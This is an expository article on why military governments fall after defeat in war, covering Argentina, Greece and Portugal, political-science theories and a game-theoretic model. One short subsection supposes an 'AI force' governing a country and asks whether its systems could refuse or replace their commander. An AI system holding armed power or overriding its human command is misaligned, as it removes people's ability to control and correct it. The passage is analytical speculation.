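# Military defeat and the fall of military governments

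## What military rule is and what counts as losing a war

Military rule is government by officers of the armed forces, who have usually taken power in a coup. Several such governments have fallen within days or months of losing a war, even though their command of the country's weapons and troops should make them very hard to remove. Argentina after the Falklands War of 1982 and Greece after the Cyprus crisis of 1974 are the standard examples. Writers usually add Portugal, where the army overthrew a dictatorship in 1974 after thirteen years of colonial war.

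*Military Rule*, a review of the political science on the subject by Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014), notes that officers in power should have two advantages over other autocrats. They can deter or crush opposition by force, and they lead an organization that trains every member to obey superiors. Yet rule by a group of officers does not last as long as democracy or other kinds of autocracy, and when its leader falls, he has usually been pushed out by other officers, against whom force offers little protection.

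A military government needs officer cohesion and legitimacy as well as weapons. Officer cohesion is the readiness of officers and military services to act together under one command. Legitimacy is the belief among citizens or soldiers that the rulers have a right to their obedience. Losing a war can damage either.

| Country | War | Date of defeat | Who removed whom | Civilian government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
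| Argentina | Falklands War against Britain, April–June 1982 | 14 June 1982 | Fellow officers dropped General Leopoldo Galtieri; General Reynaldo Bignone took over in July | 10 December 1983 |
| Greece | Cyprus crisis with Turkey, July 1974 | 20–23 July 1974 | Senior officers abandoned Brigadier General Dimitrios Ioannidis and called in civilian politicians | 24 July 1974 |
| Portugal | Colonial wars in Angola, Guinea and Mozambique, 1961–74 | No single date | Middle-ranking officers overthrew the prime minister, Marcelo Caetano, on 25 April 1974 | July 1976, the first government under a new constitution |

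### Juntas and strongmen

Military rule, in its widest sense, is any dictatorship whose leader is or was an officer. Geddes and colleagues call this military-led autocracy and divide it into two types. In a military regime, or junta, a group of senior officers governs and can constrain the head of government. A military strongman is an officer who rules without effective constraint from other officers. Brazil was a military regime from 1964 to 1985. The great majority of officers had supported the coup, and every few years they negotiated over who would be the next president. Idi Amin in Uganda was a strongman. Officers held some key posts under him but had little influence on basic decisions, and he had many of them murdered. The best sign of a military regime is that the officer corps can enforce term limits and manage the succession.

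Strongmen generally begin as members of a junta. The first leader after a coup depends on his colleagues, since any officer with a few hundred troops could oust him, and he keeps their support by promising to share spoils and influence. To make the promise believable, he may retire from active duty, which reduces his control over their careers, or leave the security services in their hands. The bargain is stable as long as the senior officers can guarantee their subordinates' obedience. In an army split by ethnic or personal rivalries they cannot, and the leader then has good reason to build a civilian party as a counterweight and to play the factions off against each other. Leaders who do this well stop depending on their colleagues. Augusto Pinochet in Chile gained the same independence by staying on active duty and controlling the army's promotions and retirements for sixteen years.

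How much military rule there has been depends heavily on the definition. José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Vreeland count every dictator who wears or ever wore a uniform as a military ruler, except those who served only in the Second World War. Their data contain 1,737 country-years (one country in one year) of military rule between 1946 and 2008. The narrower data of Geddes and colleagues, which exclude strongmen, contain 575, about a third as many. Even that count is somewhat broad, because it includes hybrid regimes and countries where officers controlled policy from behind an elected civilian government.

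The choice of data can reverse a finding. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans, using the broad count, found that military dictators are more likely than other autocrats to face exile, prison or death after losing office. Researchers using the narrow count found that this happens mainly to personalist rulers, meaning dictators, military or civilian, who hold power personally. These findings can both be right because more than half of the country-years in the personalist category had a current or former officer in charge. The broad count classifies those rulers as military, while the narrow count classifies them as personalist.

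Jessica Weeks separated juntas from strongmen and found that strongmen start more wars. This makes it harder to generalize about defeat, because the rulers most likely to start a war are not the ones whom colleagues can most easily remove for losing it. A culpable leader is one whom others hold responsible for taking the country into the war, and a vulnerable leader is one whom others inside the regime can remove. Galtieri, who ordered the Falklands invasion and governed with a junta, was both. A strongman may be just as culpable but far less vulnerable.

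Greece shows how loosely people use these words. *Athens Restores Civilian Rule* (1974), a news digest from the week of the collapse, calls Ioannidis the junta's "strongman", but he was neither president nor prime minister, and other officers were able to drop him within days. Greece had a military regime by the definition above, and Huntington's *How Countries Democratize* (1991), a comparative study of transitions between 1974 and 1990, classes it as one.

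### Losing the leader, the regime or the government

A government can "fall" in several senses. One is leader removal, in which the ruler loses office, whether or not the regime survives. After assassins killed Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, an officer from the same inner circle, took over, and the same group kept governing by the same rules.

A regime collapses when a different group takes power and brings its own rules for choosing leaders. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, uses the example of Iran in 1979, when the shah's monarchy gave way to clerics who arrested most of the old elite still in the country. Iran remained an autocracy, so anyone looking only for democratization would miss the change. Coups by one officer against another are harder to classify. The paper treats such a coup as a change of leader if the successor comes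 from the same inner circle, and as a change of regime if the ruling group changes, for instance from one ethnic group to another.

In a return to the barracks, officers hand government to civilians and the armed forces continue as an institution. Brazil's officers did this in 1985, largely on their own terms. According to Huntington, departing officers almost always asked for guarantees that nobody would prosecute them for what they had done in power and that the armed forces would keep their institutional role and autonomy. Brazilian civilians had little choice but to agree. Civilian leaders in Greece and Argentina refused the same requests, which suggests that defeat may affect the terms of departure as well as its timing.

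Among autocracies since the Second World War, only about 45 percent of leadership changes brought a change of regime, and fewer than a quarter brought democracy. Geddes and colleagues calculate that treating every fall of a leader as the fall of a regime underestimates the durability of autocracies by about 50 percent, while counting only democratizations as regime failures overestimates it by 100 percent.

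In military regimes, the estimated yearly risk is between 16 and 20 percent that the leader is ousted, depending on the source, and about 13 percent that the regime fails. The figures for leaders exclude natural deaths and foreign invasions. Studies of war and political survival often compare such risks using a hazard ratio, the factor by which some condition multiplies the risk of losing office at a given moment, so a ratio of 2 means double the risk.

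Argentina's officers surrendered in June 1982 and held the election that ended their regime sixteen months later, in October 1983. At a background rate of 13 percent a year, roughly one military regime in six would end in any sixteen-month period, so the timing is weaker evidence than it seems that defeat caused the collapse. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for Galtieri's removal within days of the surrender, or for the Greek junta's resignation three days after Turkish troops landed on Cyprus.

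### Kinds of defeat

Defeat means failing to achieve the aims of a war, through surrender, loss of territory or forced withdrawal. Defeats so defined can put a military government under quite different kinds of pressure.

The plainest form of defeat is surrender in the field, as when Argentina's garrison on the Falklands surrendered on 14 June 1982. Both the date and the loser were clear, and the rest of Argentina's armed forces remained intact at home, able to act against those who had ordered the war.

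Greece in 1974 is better described as exposure, because the regime broke when it had to face a general war with Turkey that was never fought. The junta instigated a coup in Cyprus on 15 July to unite the island with Greece, and Turkey invaded five days later. The historian Antonis Klapsis connects the regime's collapse to the disaster that followed, in which Turkey eventually occupied almost 40 percent of the island. But Turkey took most of that territory in August, after the junta had fallen. In July the officers faced a Turkish bridgehead and the prospect of a wider war that they had brought on and were in no condition to fight. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus marks anniversary of 1974 coup d'etat* (2026) reports that this fiasco led senior officers to withdraw their support from Ioannidis.

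Portugal could not win its colonial wars, but an unwinnable stalemate is different from a defeat. *Decolonization in Portuguese Africa* (Oliveira 2017) describes the armed forces' dissatisfaction with "a stalemate that had no end in sight". Miguel Cardina's chapter in *Dictatorships and Democracies in Greece, Spain and Portugal* (Avgeridis, Fytili and Kornetis 2026) refers to a "lost war" and a political defeat. Both descriptions can be true, because an army can hold its ground for years while the government loses the ability to keep its colonies. Such a war puts pressure on a government through accumulated cost rather than a single decisive defeat, and by the end the wars were taking 40 percent of Portugal's state budget.

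The last kind of defeat is conquest by the enemy. In Panama in 1989, American troops removed General Manuel Noriega, whose rule Huntington describes as highly personal but almost entirely dependent on military power. Huntington lists Panama with Argentina and Greece as military regimes that collapsed because of military defeat. But the case is little help in explaining why defeated officers lose power at home. An invader who occupies the capital does not need the ruler's colleagues to turn on him, and would also remove a popular ruler with a loyal army.

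Portugal therefore differs from the other two standard cases, Greece and Argentina, because its government was not military. Caetano was a civilian, as was António de Oliveira Salazar, the long-serving dictator he had replaced in 1968. The regime began with a military coup, but Huntington classes it as a personal dictatorship whose rulers had built up bases of power independent of the army. The officers who overthrew Caetano in April 1974 were entering government, whereas the Greek and Argentine officers were leaving it. Rival military factions then struggled over what kind of state Portugal would become, and the outcome remained uncertain until November 1975.

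The Portuguese army was not beaten in all its wars, either. The reference publisher EBSCO notes that the independence movement PAIGC already controlled most of Guinea, while in Angola the insurgents had split into several groups. Saying that the government "fell after losing a war" also reverses the order of events. Soldiers overthrew the government to get out of the wars, and the loss of the empire followed. Portugal recognized Guinea-Bissau's independence and withdrew its troops in September 1974, five months after the coup.

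Portugal remains useful evidence of how a long war can turn an army against its government, but weak evidence of what defeat does to officers who govern. Argentina is the only one of the three where a military regime surrendered on a battlefield, and the military stayed in office for another year and a half.

### An AI force in power

The same question applies to an AI force, meaning an armed organization in which AI systems do most of the commanding and fighting. No such force has ever governed a country, so any evidence about how one would fare after losing a war is indirect. Some of it comes from human cases. If juntas fall because senior officers can and do drop a leader who has failed, the question is whether anything inside an AI force would be able and inclined to do the same. Experiments with existing AI models can test some steps in such an argument, such as how models respond to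 orders from a commander whose plan has gone wrong, but only in artificial settings and with systems that do not govern anyone.

How well the human record applies to AI forces will depend on the kind of defeat and the kind of rule. Conquest is the simplest case, because an enemy that can destroy or seize a force can end its government whatever the force consists of. Other kinds of defeat work through the people who serve the regime, so the distinction between junta and strongman matters again. An AI force whose separate systems could refuse or replace their commander would somewhat resemble a junta. One under a single controller that no other part could check would be closer to a strongman's army, and the Greek and Argentine precedents would be a poor guide to it.

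## Theories of how defeat breaks a military government

Political scientists have proposed several ways in which defeat abroad can cause a junta to lose control at home. Defeat can undermine the regime's legitimacy, divide its officers, bring blame on its leader or weaken its capacity for coercion. More than one of these can happen at once, but each should leave distinct evidence.

### Legitimacy

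Officers who seize power often claim that they can protect the nation better than politicians. Defeat is direct evidence against this claim, so citizens and soldiers who believed it have less reason to obey the government. The government cannot last if enough people stop obeying it.

Disillusioned people pose little threat to a ruler while each thinks he is alone. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, a study of how leaders lose office, argues that defeat changes this because people take it as a sign that the leader is incompetent. The worse the defeat, the more confident each opponent can be that others will join an attempt to remove the leader. A coup also becomes less risky, since the plotters can expect less resistance and perhaps public approval. After a victory, they would have trouble justifying a coup even to their own troops.

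If a military government falls because defeat has undermined its legitimacy, its former supporters should turn against it soon after the public learns of the defeat. Censorship should delay this effect, and a regime that had promised to defend or recover territory should lose more support than one that had justified itself by economic growth. Evidence of such changes in opinion is scarce because military governments rarely allow honest opinion polls, and people tend to revise their memories of what they believed once a regime has fallen. Many juntas were also unpopular before their wars. In those countries, defeat may have changed few opinions about the officers but convinced their opponents that it was time to act. Street protests would look the same in either case, so they don't show whether defeat changed people's opinions.

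### Officer cohesion

Defeat also sets officers against one another. One service accuses another of failing to support it, and junior officers blame the generals who planned the campaign. Their careers are at stake, because a lost war often leads to a reorganization of the armed forces that pushes out officers who performed badly. As factions form, officers begin to fear that units will fight each other, and most would rather give up control of the government than risk that.

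The last step, leaving office, depends on what officers want. The political scientist Eric Nordlinger argued in 1977 that many officers who took power would "probably have much preferred to remain in the barracks" if they could have protected the army's interests from there. Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, reports a consensus among scholars that most professional soldiers value the survival and effectiveness of the military above anything else. The worst outcome for them is a civil war in which one part of the armed forces fights another. They also have much less reason to hold on to power than a strongman's clients, who may lose their livelihood along with the regime. All but the highest officials of a military regime can usually return to their careers, and nervous new governments often raise their salaries and budgets.

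Geddes's data on regimes since 1946 fit this account. Military regimes that had ended by 1998 had lasted about 9 years on average, against 15 for personalist regimes and 23 for single-party ones. They also fell in milder economic conditions. In the year before collapse, income per head had typically grown by 0.4 percent under military regimes but shrunk by about 4 percent under single-party regimes that broke down before 1993. Neither comparison measures military defeat, but both suggest that moderate trouble is enough to break a junta from within. The account should apply less well to armies that men join mainly to get rich, which Geddes says was common in countries including Nigeria and Thailand.

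If a military government falls because the armed forces lose cohesion, recriminations between services or ranks should come before any decision to give up power, and officers who argue for giving it up should mention the unity of the armed forces. They should then leave office together, with the chain of command intact.

### Blame

A less drastic remedy is for the leader's colleagues to remove him. They say that he ordered the war and present the defeat as his personal mistake. If the army and the public accept this, the rest of the group can go on governing.

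A leader must be both culpable for the war and vulnerable at home for defeat to bring him down. *Peace at What Price?* (2015), a book on why some leaders stay in wars they are unlikely to win, argues that culpable leaders who fail to win run a significantly higher risk of punishment at home than leaders with no link to the decision to go to war. A successor who had no part in starting the war may therefore find it easier to accept terms that would have ruined his predecessor.

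The signs that a junta has blamed its leader for a defeat are a quick dismissal, a successor from the same inner circle and no change in the rules for choosing leaders. Geddes notes that most coups inside military governments change the leader and preserve the regime. Blame therefore explains well why a leader is removed, but gives no reason to expect the regime to collapse. When the regime falls too, there must be another cause. The dismissal may have reopened an old quarrel over who should rule, or too many members of the junta may have approved the war for one man to take the blame.

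### Coercion

A government that few people support can still survive if its troops obey. Defeat may deprive it of those troops, because some soldiers are dead, captured or stuck at the front, and those who come home may despise the commanders who sent them. When crowds protest, the rulers must either negotiate or order a crackdown that their soldiers might refuse to carry out.

Officers who have not been defeated also worry that their subordinates will not fire on civilians. According to Geddes and colleagues, this fear and regular officers' own reluctance to repress civilians are why military rulers usually leave the task to police and security services. After the 1973 coup in Chile, some regional commanders killed many suspected leftists while others treated their prisoners humanely, and a few resisted Pinochet's effort to impose a harder line. The junta then gave the work to a centralized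 security agency. Such an agency does not normally fight in wars, so it may survive a defeat intact and allow the regime to continue repression even if the army is badly damaged.

The best evidence for the coercion argument would be soldiers who refused to shoot, or records showing that the rulers didn't give the order because they expected soldiers to refuse. If the argument is right, the regime should also give way when protests outgrow what the police can handle. If a junta falls before any large crowd has formed, a shortage of willing troops is unlikely to be the main reason.

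### A game between two factions

Geddes expressed the cohesion argument as a coordination game, in which each side cares more about acting together than about which action they take. One faction prefers to govern and the other prefers to return to the barracks, but both want above all to avoid a split. The 1999 article gives payoffs of 4 and 5 for the two ways of acting together and as little as minus 20 for a minority whose coup fails. *Authoritarian Breakdown* (Geddes 2004) drops the numbers and requires only that each faction rank its preferred joint choice first, the other joint choice second and any split below both.

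Neither version includes defeat, but a simple example with invented numbers shows how it could be added. Faction A prefers to govern, and faction B prefers to return to the barracks. Their payoffs are 5 for A and 3 for B if they govern together, 3 and 5 if they leave together, and 1 each if they split. Defeat lowers both payoffs from governing together by *d*, because the officers now face public anger, shortages and quarrels among themselves. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

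| | B governs | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **A governs** | 5 − *d*, 3 − *d* | 1, 1 |
| **A leaves** | 1, 1 | 3, 5 |

An equilibrium is an outcome that neither faction can improve for itself by changing only its own choice. Without a defeat, *d* is zero and there are two equilibria, one in which both factions govern and one in which both leave. In either, a faction that switched alone would see its payoff fall to 1. The officers may therefore stay in power for years even though B would prefer that both factions leave.

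Now suppose that *d* is 3. If they govern together, A gets 2 and B gets 0. B does better by leaving whether A governs (1 instead of 0) or leaves (5 instead of 1). A can foresee this and leaves too, since it gets 3 by leaving and only 1 by governing alone. Leaving together is the only equilibrium whenever *d* is greater than 2, because B then gets less from governing together (3 − *d*) than from a split (1).

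When *d* is below 2, the payoffs allow either outcome. Even a small defeat makes staying more fragile, because B will keep governing only if it believes the probability that A will do the same is at least 4/(6 − *d*). That threshold is two in three without a defeat, four in five when *d* is 1, and close to certainty as *d* approaches 2. A rumour that the other faction is wavering could then be enough to end the regime.

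The first move matters so much because officers act on what they expect their colleagues to do. Geddes argues that most officers will go along with a credible move back to the barracks, and that a military president is especially well placed to make one. An attempted coup in Spain in 1981 shows how these expectations work. A small group of officers seized the parliament and counted on the rest of the army to follow. King Juan Carlos telephoned the senior commanders to say that he would resist. Undecided officers could then tell which side most of their colleagues were likely to take, and the coup failed.

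Fear of a split, which Geddes uses to explain why juntas leave office, can also keep them there. Suppose the payoff from a split in the example were 0 instead of 1. Governing together would then remain an equilibrium until *d* exceeded 3. With *d* between 2 and 3, both factions would be better off leaving together, but neither might dare to go first, so they could stay in office until somebody made a move that the others trusted.

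Geddes and colleagues point out that all this applies only to juntas. Under a strongman, the other officers have no such joint decision to make, and the ruler's own fears matter much more.

### Gambling for resurrection

A ruler who sees defeat coming may try to escape its consequences by fighting on. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection, an idea George Downs and David Rocke developed in 1994. A leader who already expects to lose office over the war cannot be punished much more for losing it badly, while an unlikely victory might save him. Suppose he has a 10 percent chance of staying in office if he accepts terms now, and a 20 percent chance of winning a victory that would keep him there if he fights on. If he cares only about office, he fights on, even though the country will probably end up worse off.

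Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans object that losing office is not the worst thing that can happen to a ruler, so a sensible leader also considers how he will leave. In Goemans's data on leaders between 1919 and 2003, 80 percent of those removed by coups, revolts or other irregular means went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed within a year, compared with 8 percent of those who left by the normal rules.

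Attaching values to these fates can reverse the decision. Suppose the leader values office at 100, a safe retirement at 60, and prison or death at 0, and that a failed gamble ends in prison. Fighting on is then worth 20. If he would retire safely after a settlement, settling is worth 64 and he should stop the war. If he would go to prison after a settlement, settling is worth only 10 and he should fight on, even though his chances of keeping office are the same in both cases. Goemans used this reasoning in earlier work to explain why German and Russian leaders continued the First World War after realizing they were losing, which the odds of staying in office could not explain.

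After a defeat, the leader of a junta may face trial or worse, whereas most of his colleagues can usually return to their careers, so they have good reason to overrule him and stop the war. A strongman's subordinates cannot easily overrule him, and Geddes and colleagues suggest that strongmen may resist leaving power because they face harsher fates.

The leader's fear can spread to other officers if many of them have taken part in crimes. Argentina's military regime, unusually, divided the work of fighting internal opponents among many units and individual officers. In the worked example, suppose fear of prosecution lowers each faction's payoff from leaving together by 3, while defeat again lowers each faction's payoff from governing together by 3 and a split is still worth 1. Governing together then gives A 2 and B 0, and leaving together gives A 0 and B 2. A does better by governing whatever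 B does, and B does better by leaving whatever A does. The only equilibrium is the split that officers are supposed to fear most. Defeat alone therefore does not guarantee an orderly exit, because the officers must also expect to be reasonably safe afterwards.

### Why a foreign enemy can make leaving safer

Civilians cannot easily promise that safety, because they may withdraw an amnesty once they control the state, and officers know this. *International conflict, military rule, and violent authoritarian breakdown* (2019) argues that a lasting foreign threat makes the promise believable. Civilians who face a dangerous neighbour still need an army, and voters may punish politicians who weaken it, so officers can expect to keep their budgets and influence after they leave power. The paper finds no similar effect in other types of autocracy. A domestic insurgency gives officers no such protection,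 because the next government may make peace with the rebels or even include them.

South Korea and Burma had both been under military rule since the early 1960s, and both faced mass protests for democracy in the late 1980s. South Korea faced a serious foreign enemy in North Korea, while Burma had no such enemy but was fighting several insurgencies. In June 1987 Roh Tae-woo, the South Korean government's chosen successor, accepted direct presidential elections, and the army did not intervene. Kim Dae-jung, an opposition leader whom the regime had once sentenced to death, promised during the campaign not to punish the military. In Burma the following year, protesters rejected an offer of elections within three months because the existing government would have stayed in office to hold them. The opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi said the army should keep out of politics altogether. In September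 1988 the army crushed the movement, killing thousands.

The contrast fits the argument but is weak evidence that the foreign threat was decisive. North Korea was just as threatening in May 1980, when South Korean troops killed many civilians in Gwangju. South Korea was also much richer than Burma, had established opposition parties and depended on an American ally that opposed a crackdown. Part of the evidence from Burma is that an opposition spokesman alarmed the generals by invoking the Nuremberg trials. He did so after the 1990 election, so their alarm may help explain why they ignored its result but cannot explain the killings in 1988.

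The South Korean officers were not especially safe either. Roh won the presidency in December 1987 because the opposition split its vote, but courts later convicted both him and his predecessor, Chun Doo-hwan. Geddes observes that South Korea punished its former military rulers more severely than most countries did, although its military had been among the most successful in government. Any protection that the threat from North Korea provided went more to the army as an institution than to the men who had led it.

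The 2019 study tests the argument on a larger set of countries. It estimates that a military regime outside any enduring rivalry with another state has a 5.8 percent chance each year of breaking down with at least one death, compared with 0.6 percent for a regime in such a rivalry. The lower risk of violent breakdown could mean that regimes in a rivalry end peacefully or that they seldom end. The study acknowledges that officers who see a serious threat may decide that the country is safer with the military in power.

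Lee Jones argues instead, in *Explaining Myanmar's regime transition*, that military regimes which escape internal splits and outside unrest typically liberalize once they feel they have dealt with the crisis that made them seize power. This could explain why Burma's generals held elections in 2010 without a new foreign enemy to reassure them. It also makes the effect of defeat harder to isolate, because a junta that took power to crush guerrillas and succeeded may already be giving up power when it loses a war.

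Neither South Korea nor Burma had just been defeated, so the argument about foreign threats has to be extended to cover defeat. If the enemy is still dangerous afterward, civilians need a working army at once, and officers can leave power quickly without expecting civilians to dismantle the army. Greece in July 1974, with Turkish troops on Cyprus, comes close to this. If the war ends the danger, or the victor never threatened the homeland, the officers lack that protection and can be expected to hold out longer for guarantees. Argentina in 1982 looks more like the second case, since Britain had no intention of seizing the mainland, although Argentina also had a border dispute with Chile.

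Defeat also reduces what officers can demand. Civilians who need an army can still do without the generals who lost the war, and they may conclude that the army must be purged before it can defend the country. Felipe Agüero, whose work Geddes reviews, argued that military governments which lose wars or otherwise leave in disgrace have little leverage over the terms of their exit. Together with the argument about foreign threats, this implies that a defeated junta whose enemy remains dangerous will leave quickly, that the army will survive, and that the former rulers may stand trial. Pakistan is a reason not to rely too much on this prediction. Its military government had a long-standing rival in India, lost a war to it in 1971 and fell that year in what the 2019 study classifies as a violent collapse. The study attributes this partly to the regime's personalist character.

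### What theory cannot settle

The damage done by a defeat, *d* in the worked example, is very hard to measure. The explanation is circular if the only evidence that a defeat was damaging enough is that the regime fell. A fair test needs measures that do not depend on whether the regime fell, such as territory lost, soldiers captured or the gap between what the officers promised and what they achieved.

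The mechanisms are also hard to separate, because the same event can fit several of them. A general who resigns after a surrender may have lost the public's belief in his right to rule, the support of the other services or the loyalty of his troops. The order of events can help to distinguish between them. Protests that begin before officers start to quarrel suggest legitimacy or coercion, while the dismissal of a leader when there are no protests in the capital suggests blame or a loss of cohesion. This evidence is imperfect, since officers may act on protests or mutinies that they only expect.

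A regime's weakness may also precede the war. Goemans includes the Falklands among wars that leaders started to forestall a coup. A government in that position might have fallen soon even without a war, so attributing its collapse to defeat could overstate the effect of losing. Estimating that effect requires comparing defeated regimes, including those that survived, with similarly weak ones that won, drew or stayed at peace.

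## Argentina, 1982–83: the junta after the Falklands

The officers who seized power in Argentina in March 1976 called their government the Process of National Reorganization, or the Proceso. The commanders of the army, navy and air force formed a junta that appointed the president and had authority over him. They set out to destroy the country's left-wing guerrillas and to remake its economy. Human rights organizations estimate that about 30,000 people disappeared under military rule, according to Akdağ's *Civilian-Military Relations in the Argentinean Democratization (1983–1995)* (2006). In 1984, an official commission documented nearly 9,000 cases. By the time of the Falklands War, the guerrillas were no longer a threat and the economy was in deep recession.

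### A regime already in trouble

José Martínez de Hoz, economy minister from 1976 to 1981, opened the country to imports and foreign loans. From the end of 1978 he tried to reduce inflation by announcing small devaluations of the peso against the dollar months ahead. Prices rose faster than the peso fell, so imports became cheap, local factories closed, and firms and banks ran up debts in dollars. Several large banks failed in 1980. When the government devalued the peso repeatedly in 1981, many borrowers could no longer repay them. Output fell by about 5 percent that year and prices more than doubled.

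General Roberto Viola, who became president in March 1981, began talking to politicians about a gradual opening. In July the Radicals, the Peronists and three smaller parties formed an alliance, the Multipartidaria, to demand elections. In December the junta replaced Viola with Galtieri, who was to serve the rest of Viola's term, until March 1984, while keeping command of the army. Acosta's *La Decisión* traces the decision to occupy the islands from this reshuffle, which left Galtieri governing with Admiral Jorge Anaya of the navy and Brigadier Basilio Lami Dozo of the air force.

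On 30 March 1982 the more militant of the country's two union confederations marched on the Plaza de Mayo, the square in front of the presidential palace, to demand "peace, bread and work". Police broke up the march and arrested more than a thousand people. Three days later Argentine troops landed on the Falklands, and crowds filled the same square to cheer. Parties from left to right backed the war, as Mira notes in *The Falklands–Malvinas War and transitions to democracy in Latin America*. They were supporting a territorial claim that nearly all Argentines shared, and most of the parties still wanted the officers out of government.

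The three services were rivals as well as partners. They had divided ministries, provinces and broadcasting stations among themselves, and each had its own intelligence service. The commission that later investigated the war found that the Falklands campaign was their first joint operation and that they had held no significant joint exercise beforehand (*Informe Rattenbach*, transcribed by the Instituto de Relaciones Internacionales, 2007). The junta set up one command under an army general to seize the islands and another under a vice admiral to defend them, a split the commission attributed to inter-service politics.

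### From the surrender to the handover

General Mario Menéndez surrendered the garrison on 14 June. The news shocked Argentines, because newspapers and broadcasters had reported a string of successes and the high command had done little to correct them. The next day Galtieri called the public to the Plaza de Mayo. Those who came shouted insults at him, and police drove them out with tear gas. On 17 June the army's generals withdrew their support, and Galtieri resigned as president and army commander. General Cristino Nicolaides took over the army.

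Protest came before Galtieri's dismissal, but it is unlikely that the generals removed him because they could not control the streets. Police had cleared the Plaza de Mayo in an evening, and most of the army was on the mainland and had not fought. The dismissal looks more like an attempt to blame Galtieri, who was both culpable and vulnerable, so that the other generals could stay in power.

The attempt failed within a week because the services could not agree on a new president. The army insisted on one of its own generals. The navy and air force refused, and on 22 June they withdrew from the junta. The army then appointed Reynaldo Bignone, a retired general, on its own. He took office on 1 July, lifted the ban on party activity and promised an elected government by March 1984, when the term Galtieri had inherited from Viola would have ended anyway. The promise took the choice of the next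 president away from the junta.

The junta's minutes show the gap in meetings left by the split. *Las Actas de la Junta Militar* (García 2021) surveys the agendas of all 280 secret minutes, which came to light in 2013. The relevant volume of the Ministerio de Defensa's *Actas de la Dictadura* lists six meetings in June 1982, one in July, none in August and five in September, by which time the other services had returned to the junta. By October Anaya and Lami Dozo had also given up their commands.

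According to the editor's preface to that volume, the commanders did not discuss the islands at any meeting between April and June, apart from a decision in May to control the assets of British companies. The same three men directed the war separately, as the Military Committee. The minutes are more useful as evidence of what they wanted afterwards. The main subjects were leaving power through elections and the consequences of state terrorism. The commanders worked on an agreed account of the dead and disappeared and set up a team, which included the intelligence chiefs, to neutralize public opinion. They also decided to keep forces ready to "resume the offensive". Given how much attention they paid to the disappeared, they were evidently more worried about prosecution for repression than about the loss of the islands.

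In November 1982 the junta invited the parties to negotiate over subjects that included the disappeared, the conduct of the war and the future role of the armed forces. The parties refused. A general strike and a very large march for democracy followed in December, and at the end of February the government set the election for 30 October 1983. In April it issued a "final document" that declared the disappeared dead and described the repression as acts of service. In September it decreed the Law of National Pacification, an amnesty for crimes committed in the campaign against the guerrillas between May 1973 and 17 June 1982, the day Galtieri fell.

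Raúl Alfonsín, the Radical candidate, won the election with about 52 percent of the vote, against 40 percent for the Peronist Ítalo Luder. Bignone handed power to Alfonsín on 10 December.

### The Rattenbach inquiry

On 2 December 1982 the junta created its commission of inquiry, made up of six retired officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Benjamín Rattenbach. The commission could demand any document from any public body or private person, and nobody could refuse on grounds of secrecy. It finished on 16 September 1983 with a report of 890 numbered paragraphs and sixteen further volumes of annexes, testimony and minutes.

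The commission thought the junta had acted legitimately in trying to recover the islands, but condemned how it had done so. The commanders had taken an unprepared country to war without a plan for what would follow the landing, and had missed real chances of an honourable settlement. They had also moved too early. An embargo had stopped a shipment of aircraft and missile equipment on the docks at Marseille. The army was still discharging one year's conscripts and had only just taken in the next, and winter was approaching. If the junta had waited, planned cuts would have deprived the Royal Navy of both its light carriers.

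Each commander was also individually at fault. After visiting the islands, Galtieri had sent an extra brigade there without consulting the commanders responsible, who then struggled to supply it. His promises to the crowds had made a negotiated settlement harder. Anaya had been one of the main advocates of the occupation, but once the British arrived he kept the surface fleet out of the fighting. The commission held that this gave Britain undisputed control of the sea and demoralized the men who were still fighting. Lami Dozo had pursued his own diplomatic contacts without telling the junta. Menéndez had surrendered before using up his ammunition or losing two-thirds of his men, although the commission accepted that he was only formalizing a defeat that had already happened.

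The Rattenbach report named fourteen officers whose conduct appeared to break the military code, among them Menéndez and the three commanders, and recommended that military courts try such cases. It found no offences under the ordinary criminal code. Political misconduct by the commanders and the foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, was a matter for the junta, under a decree the junta had issued in 1976.

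The government did not publish the report. General Tomás Sánchez de Bustamante, one of the commission's two army members, leaked the main text, without its annexes, to the press, according to La Nación's *La otra cara del Informe Rattenbach*. Copies circulated for decades before President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner ordered the report's declassification on 7 February 2012. That date comes from the introduction to an online copy of Pigna's *Entrevista a Augusto Rattenbach* (2005), an interview with General Rattenbach's son.

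The commission's account of who approved what, and when, is strong evidence. Its members were officers investigating their own commanders, so its findings are most trustworthy where they reflect badly on the armed forces. It had access to orders and sworn testimony, and it criticized all three services. With two members from each, it would have had difficulty protecting one service at the expense of the others.

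The commission's report is less reliable on matters the commission had reason to avoid. The commission chose not to investigate unofficial advisers to the junta because, it said, such influence is hard to prove. It left the commanders of each service to judge their own senior officers who had stayed on the mainland. In its closing pages, the report praises the armed forces for having "fulfilled their duty with honour" against a great power. None of its charges concerned officers who abused their own conscripts, although former soldiers later told prosecutors that superiors had staked them to the ground as punishment. The commission recommended an inquiry into Lieutenant Alfredo Astiz, but only because he had surrendered his post on South Georgia without proper resistance. Astiz had infiltrated a group of relatives of the disappeared and helped to abduct some of them, and an Argentine court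 later sentenced him to life in prison for such crimes.

The commission offered an opinion on why the regime was ending, though it did not investigate the question. When listing the reasons why April 1982 was a bad time for war, it said that the country could have overcome its economic and political crisis after a victory, but that defeat would mean grave upheaval and the end of the Proceso. Six senior officers wrote this in 1983, when they already knew what had happened. It shows how men of their rank explained the collapse, but it is not independent evidence of the cause.

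### Who was to blame, and for what

The report also helps to explain why removing Galtieri did not protect the other two commanders. The commission held that because the junta was a collective body, its members were equally responsible for the decision to fight. The public record supports this. La Nación reports that Galtieri and Anaya had been discussing the islands since April 1981, and that on 5 January 1982 all three commanders took part in a decision to consider military action if diplomacy failed. The other two therefore could not plausibly blame the defeat on Galtieri alone.

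The junta would bear even more blame if it had gone to war to save its own government, because it could not then present the defeat as a loss suffered for a national cause. The march of 30 March cannot have prompted the plan, which was already months old, and the junta had decided on 26 March to land early. But the government had been unpopular long before the march. The commission found that Galtieri had confused the temporary need to revive the Proceso with a legitimate historical claim, and had let people think he wanted the political credit for himself. According to the publisher's description of Yofre's *1982. Los documentos secretos de la guerra de Malvinas* (2011), the junta expected the war to guarantee military rule until 1989.

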